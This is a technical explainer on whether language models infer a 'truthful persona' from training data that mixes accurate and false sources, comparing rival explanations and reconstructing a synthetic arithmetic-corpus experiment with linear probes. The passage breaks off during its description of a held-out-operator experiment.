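# Whether language models infer a truthful persona from training data that mixes honest and dishonest sources

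## The persona hypothesis and its rivals

Large language models learn to predict text from training data that contains many statements along with their denials. One web page states that Covid vaccines are safe, another that they cause cancer, and no label marks which page is right. Yet trained models often assign the true statement a higher probability. One explanation, the persona hypothesis, is that a model learns to group together, across many subjects, the sources that tend to be right. When a passage resembles that group's writing, the model continues it as a member of the group would.

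Joshi, Rando and colleagues proposed the persona hypothesis in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (EMNLP 2024, first posted in 2023). On what they call the classic view, a language model asked about vaccine safety should repeat whichever claim is more frequent in its training text. But several research groups had found that a simple classifier can predict whether a statement is true from a model's internal state, and it isn't obvious why learning which claims are more frequent would lead to that. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asks the more specific question of why training would favour one of two contradictory answers that occur equally often and in the same format.

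### Training, fine-tuning and probes

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. Developers run the model over a very large body of unlabelled text and adjust its parameters so that it predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. For a text $x_0, \dots, x_m$, the quantity they minimise is the next-token loss, which Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, derive in a form equivalent to

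$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_0, \dots, x_i),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Truth does not enter into it. A false sentence in the corpus pulls on the parameters in the same way as a true one. If 70 of every 100 continuations of some passage are "safe" and 30 are "dangerous", and nothing in the passage tells the two cases apart, the loss is lowest when the model assigns 0.7 and 0.3. It can do better only by finding something in the context that separates the cases.

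Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller dataset that developers choose for a purpose, such as questions paired with correct answers. The persona hypothesis predicts that fine-tuning a model on true answers about one subject should make it more truthful about unrelated ones.

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To find out what information the activations contain, researchers often train a linear probe, a term that goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The probe takes the activations $h$ at one layer and computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $\hat{y}$ is its guess at some property (say, whether the model's answer will be true), $W$ and $b$ are weights fitted on labelled examples, and $g$ turns the result into a probability. The model's own weights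 stay fixed. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that later layers may ignore what a probe finds, and that the probe may have detected a different property that correlates with the one of interest.

### The hypothesis in two parts

A source, in what follows, is whoever or whatever produces a piece of training text. (Joshi and colleagues write "agent".) A persona is a group of sources that share features, so that knowing the group helps to predict what any member will write. Joshi and colleagues assume that text comes about in steps:

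$$\theta_{\text{agent}} \sim p_{\text{agent}}(\cdot \mid \lambda_{\text{persona}}), \qquad x \sim p_{\text{text}}(\cdot \mid \theta_{\text{agent}}).$$

A persona with parameters $\lambda$ generates sources. Each source has parameters $\theta$, which may cover both its beliefs and its style, and produces statements $x$. The BBC and the New York Times are different sources with similar $\theta$ because they agree on vaccines and write in a similar register. In the paper's terms, they belong to a truthful persona, a group whose members tend to make true statements on many subjects.

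The hypothesis then makes two claims:

1. Models infer from the context which persona is at work, represent it in their activations, and generate text consistent with it.
2. They can do this only if the sources of truthful text in the training data really do share a persona, meaning that their output has common features.

A simple calculation shows why next-token loss would reward the inference in the first claim. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all sources are truthful and write a true statement 90% of the time, while the other half are dishonest and do so 10% of the time. With no context, the next statement is true with probability 0.5. If the passage opens with a true statement, the probability that its source is truthful rises to 0.9, and the probability that the next statement is true rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The uncertainty about whether the next statement is true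 falls from 1 bit to about 0.68 bits, so a model that tracks which group the source belongs to can achieve lower loss.

Nothing in this calculation requires the model to favour truth. The result would be the same if the groups were called 1 and 2. The hypothesis therefore explains how a model could tell the groups apart and switch between them, and its preference for true answers should depend on the context. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two questions. "Are COVID vaccines safe for humans?" reads like something from a truthful source and gets a true answer, while a question about why the vaccine is so deadly reads like something from the other group and gets a false one. If models prefer the truth by default, it must be because ordinary prompts look more like the truthful group's text, or because that group wrote more of the corpus.

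The argument depends largely on the second claim. Joshi and colleagues assume that no single source is right about everything. A health agency may be reliable on vaccines and an engineering handbook on bridges, but learning that the agency is right about vaccines reveals nothing about the handbook unless something connects the two. Without that connection, a model could still learn which sources are right about which subjects, but it would have no general distinction between true and false to apply to a new subject.

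### Where the picture comes from

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) introduced the idea that a model infers who is writing. It imagines an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and no byline. Many articles are coherent even though the encyclopedia as a whole is not, and to predict an article's sixth proposition well, a model has to infer the kind of author from the first five. The same applies to real text. To plausibly continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model needs some grasp of what else a person with this belief would believe, even though the belief is false and presumably rare in the corpus.

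Andreas's formal version has a step that the later one lacks. An agent with beliefs $B$ and desires $D$ forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and the intention produces the utterance $U$:

$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I).$$

The model is trained only on the utterances. Andreas concludes that one should not expect a model trained on authors who disagree to hold its own belief about a disputed proposition, since beliefs belong to the authors it simulates. Joshi and colleagues drop the intention step and add a level on top, the persona, which links sources across subjects. This level makes it conceivable that a model that only simulates authors could draw a general distinction between true and false.

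Later papers vary in how they use "persona". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, which is closer to a single source as the term is used here. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) traces the idea forward to the Persona Selection Model, a 2026 account of chatbots in which pretraining teaches many personas and further training selects and refines one of them as the assistant.

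### Four rival explanations

A preference for true statements could have other causes, and an experiment supports the persona hypothesis only so far as it excludes them.

**Frequency.** The true answer may be the more common one in the training data. This is the classic view, and it is probably at least part of the explanation. It also doesn't require the model to distinguish between sources.

**Style.** Accurate text tends to be formal and well spelled, so a model might judge claims by their style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, propose that models learn which features of a text correlate with agreement with most other data, and use those features to decide between conflicting claims. Newspaper reports agree with other text more often than novels do, so models favor claims written in newspaper style. Joshi and colleagues list formality among the features that might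 hold the truthful persona together, and say they are agnostic about which features actually do so. Style therefore competes with a stronger reading of their hypothesis, in which the model tracks something about truth itself. They concede that as long as nobody knows the features, or whether they are spurious, it is hard to conclude that models have robustly learned what truthfulness is. A carefully edited hoax would fool a model that had learned only the style. On the other side, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, argue that a model could distinguish true statements from false ones without any verbal cues if true statements tend to appear near other true ones, as in the numerical example above.

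**Ease of prediction.** A model that has learned the rule for multiplication can predict every correct product in the corpus, but it has to memorise errors that follow no pattern one by one. Minimising next-token loss is equivalent to finding a short code for the data, which suggests that training would favour answers that compress well. True answers would have an advantage because they are regular, so an equally regular false rule should be learned just as easily. Krestnikov presents this reasoning as motivation for experiments, not as an established mechanism. Joshi and colleagues make true and false answers equally hard to compute in their artificial corpus, and they leave open whether truth is "simpler" in real text.

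A model might memorise, for each pair of source and subject, whether the source is right. With 20 sources and 50 subjects, it would need 1,000 entries, whereas a persona would need only one label per source. A large model could still store all 1,000, and on the subjects in the training data it would behave identically to a model that had inferred a persona.

The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for a source on a held-out subject, meaning one that other sources covered in training but that source did not. The table lists each explanation's prediction, assuming nothing else in the corpus interferes.

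| Explanation | Predicted answer for a source on a held-out subject |
|---|---|
| Truthful persona | True if the source was truthful elsewhere, false if it was dishonest elsewhere |
| Frequency | The most common answer in the corpus, whatever the source |
| Style | The answer typical of text in that style; no difference between sources that write alike |
| Ease of prediction | The more regular answer, whatever the source; no preference if both are equally regular |
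| Memorised pairs | Nothing systematic, since the entry for that source and subject is empty |

The persona and style explanations make the same predictions whenever truthful sources can be identified by their style. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to remove differences in style or vary them independently of truth.

The hypothesis has a weakness too, because "persona" is a loose notion. Joshi and colleagues consider the possibility that a few statements on the web carry explicit verdicts, for example from fact-checking sites, and that models use these to sort the rest. They count this as compatible with their hypothesis, since a verdict is one more feature by which to group text. Such a broad definition makes the first claim hard to refute. The second claim is easier to test, because if it is true, removing the shared features should also remove the ability to carry truthfulness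 over to new subjects.

### "Truthful", "false" and "dishonest"

For real text, Joshi and colleagues call a statement truthful if it agrees with facts that most experts in the field accept. Untruthful text is plausible but incorrect material that exists online, such as conspiracy theories. They exclude errors that a model makes up without a basis in its training data.

In an artificial corpus, the experimenter decides what is true, sometimes arbitrarily. Joshi and colleagues give each invented arithmetic symbol two meanings and choose at random which one counts as correct. Ravfogel and colleagues treat the answer that is frequent in training as the true one, so their design cannot test cases where the true answer is the less frequent one. Krestnikov counts a mathematical derivation as true if it is correct and an encyclopedia paragraph as true if it is factually accurate. A truthful source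 here therefore means one that usually gives the answer the experimenter has designated true, and a dishonest source means one that usually gives a false answer.

"Dishonest" is a convenient but misleading word for the sources of false text in these experiments. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. Truthfulness can therefore be checked without knowing what the system believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the receiver to accept as true. The program that generates a corpus looks up the designated answer, draws a random number, and prints either that answer or a false one. It has no belief that the printed answer could contradict, and no intention to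 mislead anyone. Both could be added at Andreas's intention step, but the picture that Joshi and colleagues use omits that step. A sincere crank and a cynical propagandist who make the same false claims would look the same in these corpora. Such experiments are therefore evidence about how models handle false text, but provide very little evidence about whether a model would itself lie.

### Why researchers build artificial corpora

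In web text, truth correlates with many other features. A public health agency and a conspiracy site differ in accuracy, but also in vocabulary, spelling, subject matter and how often other pages repeat their claims. A probe that separates their statements inside a model might be detecting any of these differences. Ravfogel and colleagues say they built a toy world because style, topic and frequency all act as proxies for truth in natural text.

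The direct remedy would be to change the training data of a full-sized model and observe the effect. Barez and colleagues regard controlled manipulation of training data as the strongest kind of evidence about how data shapes a model's abilities, but they note that researchers seldom do it at realistic scale because of the cost. The notable exception they cite is a study of a different question, in which researchers trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment needs only a four-layer network, so they can train it repeatedly on corpora that differ in a single respect.

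A generator also lets the experimenter fix in advance what each rival explanation predicts. If every question appears once with its true answer and once with a false one, frequency doesn't favor either answer. If all sources use one template, the model can't tell them apart by style. If the false answers follow a rule as regular as the one behind the true answers, both are equally easy to predict.

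## Deciding which sources are truthful, and about what

An experimenter who builds a corpus has to decide which sources are truthful about which subjects. These decisions can be written as a grid with a row for each source and a column for each subject. Each cell holds the probability that the source gives the designated true answer on that subject. Joshi and colleagues fill the cells with random values above 0.8 where a source is truthful and below 0.2 where it isn't, so no source is always right or always wrong on any subject. The calculations below use the averages, 0.9 and 0.1.

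The table lists six ways to fill the grid.

| Corpus | Who is truthful about what | What an experimenter can learn | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly truthful | Every source, on every subject | How well the model learns the task, and how a measurement reads when the corpus contains nothing false | Whether the model can tell true from false |
| Wholly dishonest, one coherent false rule | No source; all make the same errors | That a model learns whatever its corpus agrees on | Everything about truth, since the corpus is a truthful one under another name |
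| Wholly dishonest, random errors | No source; the errors follow no pattern | How the model behaves when no answer is predictable | Whether it would prefer a true answer if it saw one |
| Clustered | Some sources on every subject, the others on none | Whether the model carries a source's record over to a held-out subject | Whether it favours the truthful group |
| Crossed | Each source on some subjects only | Whether the carry-over disappears when no group is truthful throughout | Little by itself; it serves as the comparison for a clustered corpus |
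| Mostly truthful | Every source, most of the time, with its own errors | Whether the model can be right more often than its sources | Whether it distinguishes between sources |

### When all sources behave alike

A wholly truthful corpus is useful mainly for calibration. If a model that has seen only correct answers still gives wrong ones a good deal of probability, a low score on a mixed corpus means little, and Krestnikov trains control models for this reason. But such a corpus gives the model no contrast to learn. When every source is truthful, knowing that the present one is truthful doesn't help to predict its next statement. (In the fully trainable networks of Ravfogel and colleagues, no internal distinction between true and false emerged when every training sequence was true.)

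Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) report an analogous finding about toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained several copies of a one-billion-parameter model on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of posts from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the corpus. Then they trained linear probes on different parts of each model to tell toxic text from harmless text. On average, the probes were more accurate in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the one trained on none, but only by about one percentage point. This is fairly weak support for the point about contrast. Filtered web text probably still contains some toxicity, and toxic language has a distinctive vocabulary, which false statements need not have.

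Suppose every source is dishonest and follows the same false rule. For example, an invented arithmetic symbol might mean addition under its "true" interpretation and subtraction under its "false" one, so applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5 or 1. If every source uses the false interpretation, the corpus contains only the answer 1. But if we called subtraction the true interpretation and addition the false one, we would describe the same text as wholly truthful.

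A model trained from scratch receives only the characters, so it ends up with the same parameters, activations and answers under either description. An experimenter will report that the model is nearly always wrong if they call subtraction false, and that it has near-perfect accuracy if they call it true. In the first case the model has learned the falsehood as fact, and no test of the model could show otherwise. This relabelling argument doesn't require perfectly consistent sources. If they all use the false rule 90% of the time, swapping the names "true" and "false" gives a corpus that is 90% truthful.

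The argument requires that the model have no other information about what is true. A model already trained on ordinary text assigns higher probability to some claims about capitals and presidents than to others, so a corpus of false capitals isn't interchangeable with a corpus of true ones. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, fine-tune a pretrained GPT-2 and avoid this problem by giving every person and place in their knowledge base a fictional name.

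If errors are random, the model has no consistent false answer to learn. When there are ten possible answers and the sources never give the correct one, the model can do no better than assign each wrong answer a probability of 1/9. This assumes that the generator draws a new error every time a question comes up. If it draws one error per question and repeats it, the model can memorise that error like any other arbitrary fact. A short list of answers creates a different problem, because the correct answer stands out as the only one that never appears. After 50 independent errors on the same question, there is a 98% chance that all nine wrong answers have appeared. Ravfogel and colleagues avoid this cue by drawing their false answers from the whole list, including the correct one.

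Sources may also be equally fallible, each making its own errors. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the data. They prove that low-temperature sampling, in which the model nearly always outputs its most probable answer, can produce this effect. Ordinary sampling chooses answers in proportion to their probabilities.

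Abreu and colleagues tested the same idea with facts. Each simulated source was right about a fixed fraction of the facts in the knowledge base and had independent errors in place of the rest. With 100 sources that were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model still answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The correct answer to any one question is usually the most common, because about 20 sources give it while the other 80 are spread over many wrong answers. With ordinary sampling, accuracy stayed close to that of a single source.

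So a model can be much more accurate than its sources without telling them apart. Because frequency alone can explain that accuracy, this kind of corpus is a poor test of the persona hypothesis. The frequency explanation depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the 80 mistaken sources had shared one misconception, it would have outnumbered the truth by four to one.

### Clustered against crossed

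The persona hypothesis is about what a source's record on some subjects implies for its reliability on others. Testing it requires two corpora that differ only in what the record implies.

Suppose an unknown source has just been right on subjects 1 and 2. How likely is it to be right on subject 3?

Take a clustered corpus with two sources, one truthful on everything and one on nothing. The truthful source would be right on both subjects with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the dishonest one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Since either source was equally likely beforehand, the unknown source is the truthful one with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. The chance that it is right on subject 3 is

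$$\frac{0.81 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times 0.1}{0.81 + 0.01} = \frac{0.730}{0.82} \approx 0.89.$$

A crossed corpus might have four subjects and six sources, each truthful about a different pair of subjects. Before any evidence, all six sources are equally likely.

| Source truthful on | Chance of being right on 1 and 2 | Chance of being right on 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
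| 1 and 3 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Sum | 1.18 | | 0.270 |

The answer is 0.270/1.18, or about 0.23. The unknown source is most likely the one that is truthful about subjects 1 and 2 (probability 0.69), and that source is usually wrong about subject 3.

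In both corpora, half of the statements about each subject are true. In the crossed corpus, this is because three of the six sources are truthful on each subject. A model that ignored sources would therefore put the chance of a true answer at 0.5 in both cases. The number of sources doesn't affect the result, because a clustered corpus with three truthful and three dishonest sources also gives 0.89. The only remaining difference is how the truthful cells are arranged in the grid, so a difference in the model's answers on subject 3 must come from that arrangement.

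The crossed figure is 0.23 rather than 0.5 because each source is truthful on only two subjects, and a source that has been right on two has probably reached that limit. A model that tracks sources well should therefore predict that the source will be wrong on another subject. The effect fades with more subjects. If there are 20 subjects and sources for every possible choice of ten truthful ones, the figure is 0.47. An experimenter can get exactly 0.5 with four subjects by including all 16 possible patterns of truthfulness, but one of those sources is then truthful on everything, so the corpus is no longer strictly crossed.

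Several other things have to match for the comparison to be fair.

The most obvious thing to match between the clustered and crossed corpora is the overall rate of truth. If the clustered corpus contains more true statements, a model that only follows frequency will look more truthful there. The corpora that Joshi and colleagues describe have different rates. For their probing experiment, half the sources in the clustered corpus are truthful, so its truth rate is about 0.5. In the crossed corpus, four sources are truthful on non-overlapping sets of subjects, so at most one of the four is truthful on any subject and the rate can't be much above 0.3. Their test on held-out subjects has a smaller mismatch, about 0.63 against 0.5 among the three sources that cover every subject.

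Comparing sources with good and bad records on the same held-out subject partly solves this problem within a single corpus. A higher rate of truth would raise the model's answers for both kinds of source, so it can't explain a gap between them. In the clustered example, the chance of being right on subject 3 is 0.89 after two right answers and 0.11 after two wrong ones. In the crossed example with six sources, the order reverses, with a chance of 0.23 after two right answers and 0.77 after two wrong ones.

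Sources must also write equally often about the subjects they get right and the ones they get wrong. Abreu and colleagues show what happens otherwise. In a second experiment, their sources are specialists, each reliable in some areas of the knowledge base. A source with accuracy $s$ in an area includes a fact from that area with probability

$$\alpha s + (1 - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ controls how far sources keep to what they know. At $\alpha = 0$ they write about everything alike. At $\alpha = 1$, a source with accuracy 0.9 in one area and 0.1 in another writes nine times as often about facts from the first. If half the sources have accuracy 0.9 on a subject and half 0.1, the share of true statements about it rises from 0.5 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.82 at $\alpha = 1$.

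With enough specialists and $\alpha$ close to 1, the model reached near-perfect accuracy even when each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The accompanying theory's explanation is that, with two sources, the model can outperform both only if, averaged over the questions, each tends to write more where it is the more accurate one. This probably describes real text quite well, since lawyers write more about law than about virology. But a crossed corpus with uneven coverage could therefore produce a truthful model through frequency alone, and an experimenter might then conclude that personas are unnecessary.

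The crossed grid also requires the model to learn more than the clustered grid does, and this difference is harder to remove. The clustered grid can be summarised with one label per source, but in the crossed grid, with six sources and four subjects, the model must learn which two subjects each source is truthful about. If the model hasn't learned the crossed corpus well, its answers on held-out subjects will look unsystematic for that reason alone. The experimenter should therefore first check that the model reproduces each source's behaviour on the subjects it saw in training.

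### Which group is the truthful one?

By the relabelling argument, a clustered corpus doesn't test whether models favour truth, at least when the two groups of sources are equally large and their rules equally simple. Swapping the names "true" and "false" on every subject makes the truthful sources dishonest and vice versa, but the corpus is still evenly split. The data fit both descriptions equally well, so they give the model no reason to prefer the group that the experimenter calls truthful.

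In Andreas's encyclopedia, with its three kinds of author, neither of the two rival sets of beliefs counts as the true one. To try the thought experiment on a small scale, Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a recurrent network (an older kind of language model) on them without author labels. When the network generated new articles, 31% fitted an author who holds the first set of beliefs and 33% an author who holds the second. The remaining 36% fitted only an author who believes both. A linear probe of the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first group, the network wrote that group's propositions 89% of the time. The network had therefore learned to infer groups of authors and could be made to imitate a chosen group.

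Statisticians have the same problem with crowdsourcing, where many workers label the same items and nobody knows the correct labels. In the standard model, due to Dawid and Skene, worker $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ on every yes/no question, and the analyst estimates the answers $x$ and the abilities $p$ together. But if one reverses every answer and replaces every $p_i$ with $1 - p_i$, the observed labels $Y$ are exactly as probable as before:

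$$\Pr(Y \mid x, p) = \Pr(Y \mid 1 - x,\; 1 - p).$$

Analysts get a unique solution only by adding an assumption. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, list the usual ones: every worker does at least as well as chance, the workers do so on average, or one particular worker does.

A stronger version of the relabelling argument applies to corpora like that of Joshi and colleagues, where the experimenter chooses the true meaning of each symbol separately and at random. If we swap the names on subject 3 only, the characters still don't change, but the group that was truthful throughout is now wrong about subject 3, and the other group is right only about subject 3. Under this description no group is truthful throughout, so the corpus counts as crossed.

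What the model learns therefore depends on whether the sources form camps whose members agree on every subject. The crossed corpus with six sources has no such camps under any choice of names, so the comparison between the two designs is still valid. A positive result would show that a model infers which camp a source belongs to and applies this to subjects on which it has never seen that source, as the first part of the persona hypothesis predicts. Calling one of the camps a *truthful* persona adds information that the model can't get from the corpus.

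### What could break the symmetry

Real text isn't symmetric, and there are at least three ways in which it could favour the truthful group.

Frequency is the simplest cue to which sources are truthful, but it favours them only while the truth is the majority view. In Krestnikov's unequal mixes, the model preferred a coherent false rule once that rule had the larger share of the corpus.

Truth discovery algorithms try to extract correct values from conflicting databases more accurately than a majority vote would. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), they generally rate a source as reliable if it often provides trustworthy information, and accept a claim if reliable sources support it. This can identify a correct minority answer that a vote would miss. But the algorithm has to estimate reliability from the same conflicting claims, so if the larger group of sources makes the same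 errors on every question, the algorithm will most likely rate that group as the reliable one. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) compares 12 of these methods and reports that none did significantly better than guessing when many sources were unreliable and each item had few conflicting values.

The symmetry also breaks if dishonest sources give different wrong answers. Suppose three sources are truthful and three are dishonest, and each dishonest source picks its errors independently from nine wrong answers. Two truthful sources will usually agree, while two errors match only one time in nine. Swapping the names no longer gives an equivalent corpus, because the scattered answers can't all be true. The correct answer is now the most common answer to each question, even though the corpus contains as many false statements as true ones. Krestnikov finds a modest preference for correct answers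 over random errors in the larger models, but no preference for them over errors that follow a coherent rule in the main experiments. The way the experimenter writes the falsehoods can therefore determine whether a model appears to favour truth, even if the grid of sources and subjects stays the same.

Finally, true statements may be more consistent with the rest of the corpus. A false claim about the boiling point of water conflicts with cookbooks and chemistry lessons. But the invented symbols in Joshi and colleagues' corpus are unrelated, so an answer about one can't contradict an answer about another.

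Logical consistency alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) describe a method that sorts answers to yes/no questions into two groups by finding a consistent pattern in a model's activations. The method doesn't identify which group is the true one, but they suggest a way to find out. If two statements fall into opposite groups, exactly one of them is true, so "both are true" must be false and "at least one is true" must be true. This would expose a source that inverts every truth, including the truth of compound statements, but not a source with false but consistent beliefs, because that source would also reject the first compound statement and accept the second.

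Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for any yes/no property of the questions, however arbitrary, some classifier satisfies the method's consistency criterion perfectly. In one experiment, they added a sentence to each film review stating whether a fictional Alice thought it was positive. The method then produced a classifier that predicted Alice's opinion and was largely insensitive to whether the review was actually positive.

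Explicit verdicts, such as those on fact-checking websites, might be better evidence of which sources are truthful. In the crowdsourcing model, knowing that one worker is better than chance is enough, and in principle a few trusted fact-checkers could play the same role for a corpus. But the language model would need some basis for relying on them. If the dishonest group published an equal number of fact-checks supporting its own claims, swapping the two groups' names would again leave the corpus unchanged.

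## A worked build: the arithmetic corpus

Joshi and colleagues first tested the persona hypothesis on an existing language model. They then built a corpus of invented arithmetic, in which they could decide which sources were truthful about what. They wrote a program to generate equations under the names of a few made-up sources, and trained small networks on the output. Later designs changed several of the corpus's assumptions. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues and Krestnikov both left the source unmarked, and both tried random false answers instead of a consistent false rule. The original is still a good place to start, because it compares clustered and crossed corpora directly and is simple enough to rebuild from a short description.

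### The generator

Every line of the corpus has the same form:

```
source | x op y = z
```

The vertical bar is a separator, x and y are whole numbers, and op is an invented operator with a true and a false meaning. In the first experiment both meanings are additions with a constant thrown in:

$$\text{op}^T(x, y) = x + y + r_1, \qquad \text{op}^F(x, y) = x + y + r_2.$$

The generator draws the constants $r_1$ and $r_2$ at random from the range 0 to 70, separately for each operator. Suppose it draws 12 (true) and 45 (false) for op1, and 60 (true) and 31 (false) for op2. If A and B are truthful sources and C is a dishonest one, the corpus might contain these lines:

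```
A | 37 op1 58 = 107
C | 37 op1 58 = 140
A | 4 op2 90 = 154
C | 4 op2 90 = 125
B | 21 op1 6 = 72
```

The last line is a lapse. B is truthful on op1 but here gives 21 + 6 + 45, the false answer. Such lapses occur because each source $a$ has, for each operator, a probability $p_{(a,\text{op})}$ of using the true meaning:

$$z = \begin{cases} \text{op}^T(x, y) & \text{with probability } p_{(a,\text{op})} \\ \text{op}^F(x, y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

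These probabilities fill the cells of the last section's grid, and each is a random value above 0.8 or below 0.2. Joshi and colleagues avoided exactly 0 and 1 to stay closer to real text.

The two rules are equally regular and all lines share one template, so this design eliminates ease of prediction and style as explanations. The network can identify a source only by its tag, the single token at the start of the line. Because the constants are random, "true" is just a name for one of the two rules, and the relabelling argument applies in full.

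In the first experiment, x and y run from 1 to 100, which gives 10,000 pairs. The corpus has one line for every combination of source, operator and pair. With four sources and $m$ operators, that makes 40,000 × $m$ lines, or 320,000 for 8 operators and 800,000 for 20. Joshi and colleagues used 8, 12, 16 and 20 operators, and each time randomly assigned 70% of the lines to the training set and the rest to the test set.

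This split is by line, not by arithmetic problem. For the test line that begins "A | 37 op1 58 =", the chance that the training set contains the same problem under at least one of the other three sources is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. A network could therefore do well on the test lines by memorising that the answer to 37 op1 58 is either 107 or 140, without learning to add. This matters little for the persona hypothesis, which is about how the network chooses between the two answers, but testing whether the network has learned the rules themselves would require holding out whole problems.

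### The network

Joshi and colleagues trained a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, from scratch to predict the next token. It has 4 layers with 4 attention heads each, and its activations are 128 numbers wide. The vocabulary has one token for each source, operator, and digit, plus the separator, the equals sign, and markers for the start and end of a line. The network therefore reads and writes numbers one digit at a time.

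Training ran for 20,000 steps of 512 examples each, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. If each example is one line, the network processed about 10 million lines, which is roughly 46 passes through the training set with 8 operators and 18 passes with 20 operators. Either number of passes is ample for memorising individual lapses like B's.

With feed-forward layers of the usual width, the network would have around 800,000 parameters, less than a quarter as many as the smallest model in Krestnikov's experiments. It could still easily memorise which sources are truthful about which operators, since four sources and 20 operators make only 80 pairs.

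### Probing across operators

The first experiment tests whether a linear probe can predict if a network's answer will be true before the network starts writing it. Joshi and colleagues trained networks on two kinds of corpus. In the clustered corpus, sources A and B are truthful on all operators and C and D on none. In the crossed corpus, each source is truthful on a different quarter of the operators, so every operator has exactly one truthful source.

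The probe's input is the network's activations at the equals sign in one layer. The experimenters trained it on 5,000 examples that use half of the operators and tested it on 5,000 that use the other half. They did this three times with different random halves. The probe's score is F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of its "truthful" labels that are correct with the share of truthful answers it labels "truthful". The experimenters reported the score from the best layer.

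The probe scored higher in the clustered corpus than in the crossed corpus for every number of operators, and its scores varied more from run to run in the crossed corpus. Joshi and colleagues take this as support for the second claim of their hypothesis, that a model can tell true from false only if the truthful sources form a group. They suspect that without such a group, the probe generalises arbitrarily to operators it hasn't seen.

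The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe can succeed in the clustered corpus even if the network has no persona. All four sources appear in the probe's training examples, so the probe only has to learn that A and B go with true answers and C and D with false ones, which is equally true for the other half of the operators. A trained network almost certainly represents the source at the equals sign, since predicting the answer requires it. Even an untrained network would probably carry enough of the source tag forward for a linear probe to detect. Testing on new operators excludes a probe that memorises pairs of source and operator, as intended, but a probe that memorises the four sources would still pass.

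The poor scores in the crossed corpus also follow largely from the grid. Each source is truthful on two of the 8 operators. If both operators on which source A is truthful land in the probe's training half, the probe will tend to associate A with true answers, but A is dishonest on all four test operators. If both land in the test half, the reverse happens. For any given source, one of these happens in 3 out of 7 random splits. This alone would make the scores vary a good deal between runs, whatever the network had learned.

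A stricter version would also hold out sources, training the probe only on A and C and testing it on B and D. The probe could succeed only if the network represents B like A and D like C, as the persona hypothesis predicts. It would fail on an untrained network, whose tokens for A and B have nothing in common.

F1 also depends on the share of answers that are true, which differs between the two corpora. If the network always gives each source's usual answer, half of its answers are true in the clustered corpus and a quarter in the crossed one. A useless probe that calls everything truthful would then have an F1 of 0.67 on the clustered corpus and 0.40 on the crossed one. The bias reverses under the variant of F1 that averages over both classes according to their size, where a probe that always names the larger class gets 0.33 on the clustered corpus and 0.64 on the crossed one. Testing on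 equal numbers of true and false examples would remove the problem, and Ravfogel and colleagues later did this with their probes. Reporting the best layer probably matters less, and if anything it works against the hypothesis, since taking a maximum inflates noisy scores more than stable ones.

### The fourth operator

The second experiment is more informative, because the network itself has to extend a source's behaviour to an operator on which it never saw that source. There are seven sources, A to G, and four operators. The network trains on A, B and C with all four operators, but on D, E, F and G with only the first three, so the fourth is held out for D to G. On the first three operators, D is always dishonest, G is always truthful, and E and F are in between.

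The clustered and crossed corpora differ only in what A, B and C do:

- In the clustered corpus, A and B are truthful on all four operators and C on none.
- In the crossed corpus, A is truthful on operators 1 and 2, B on operators 3 and 4, and C on one operator from each of these pairs.

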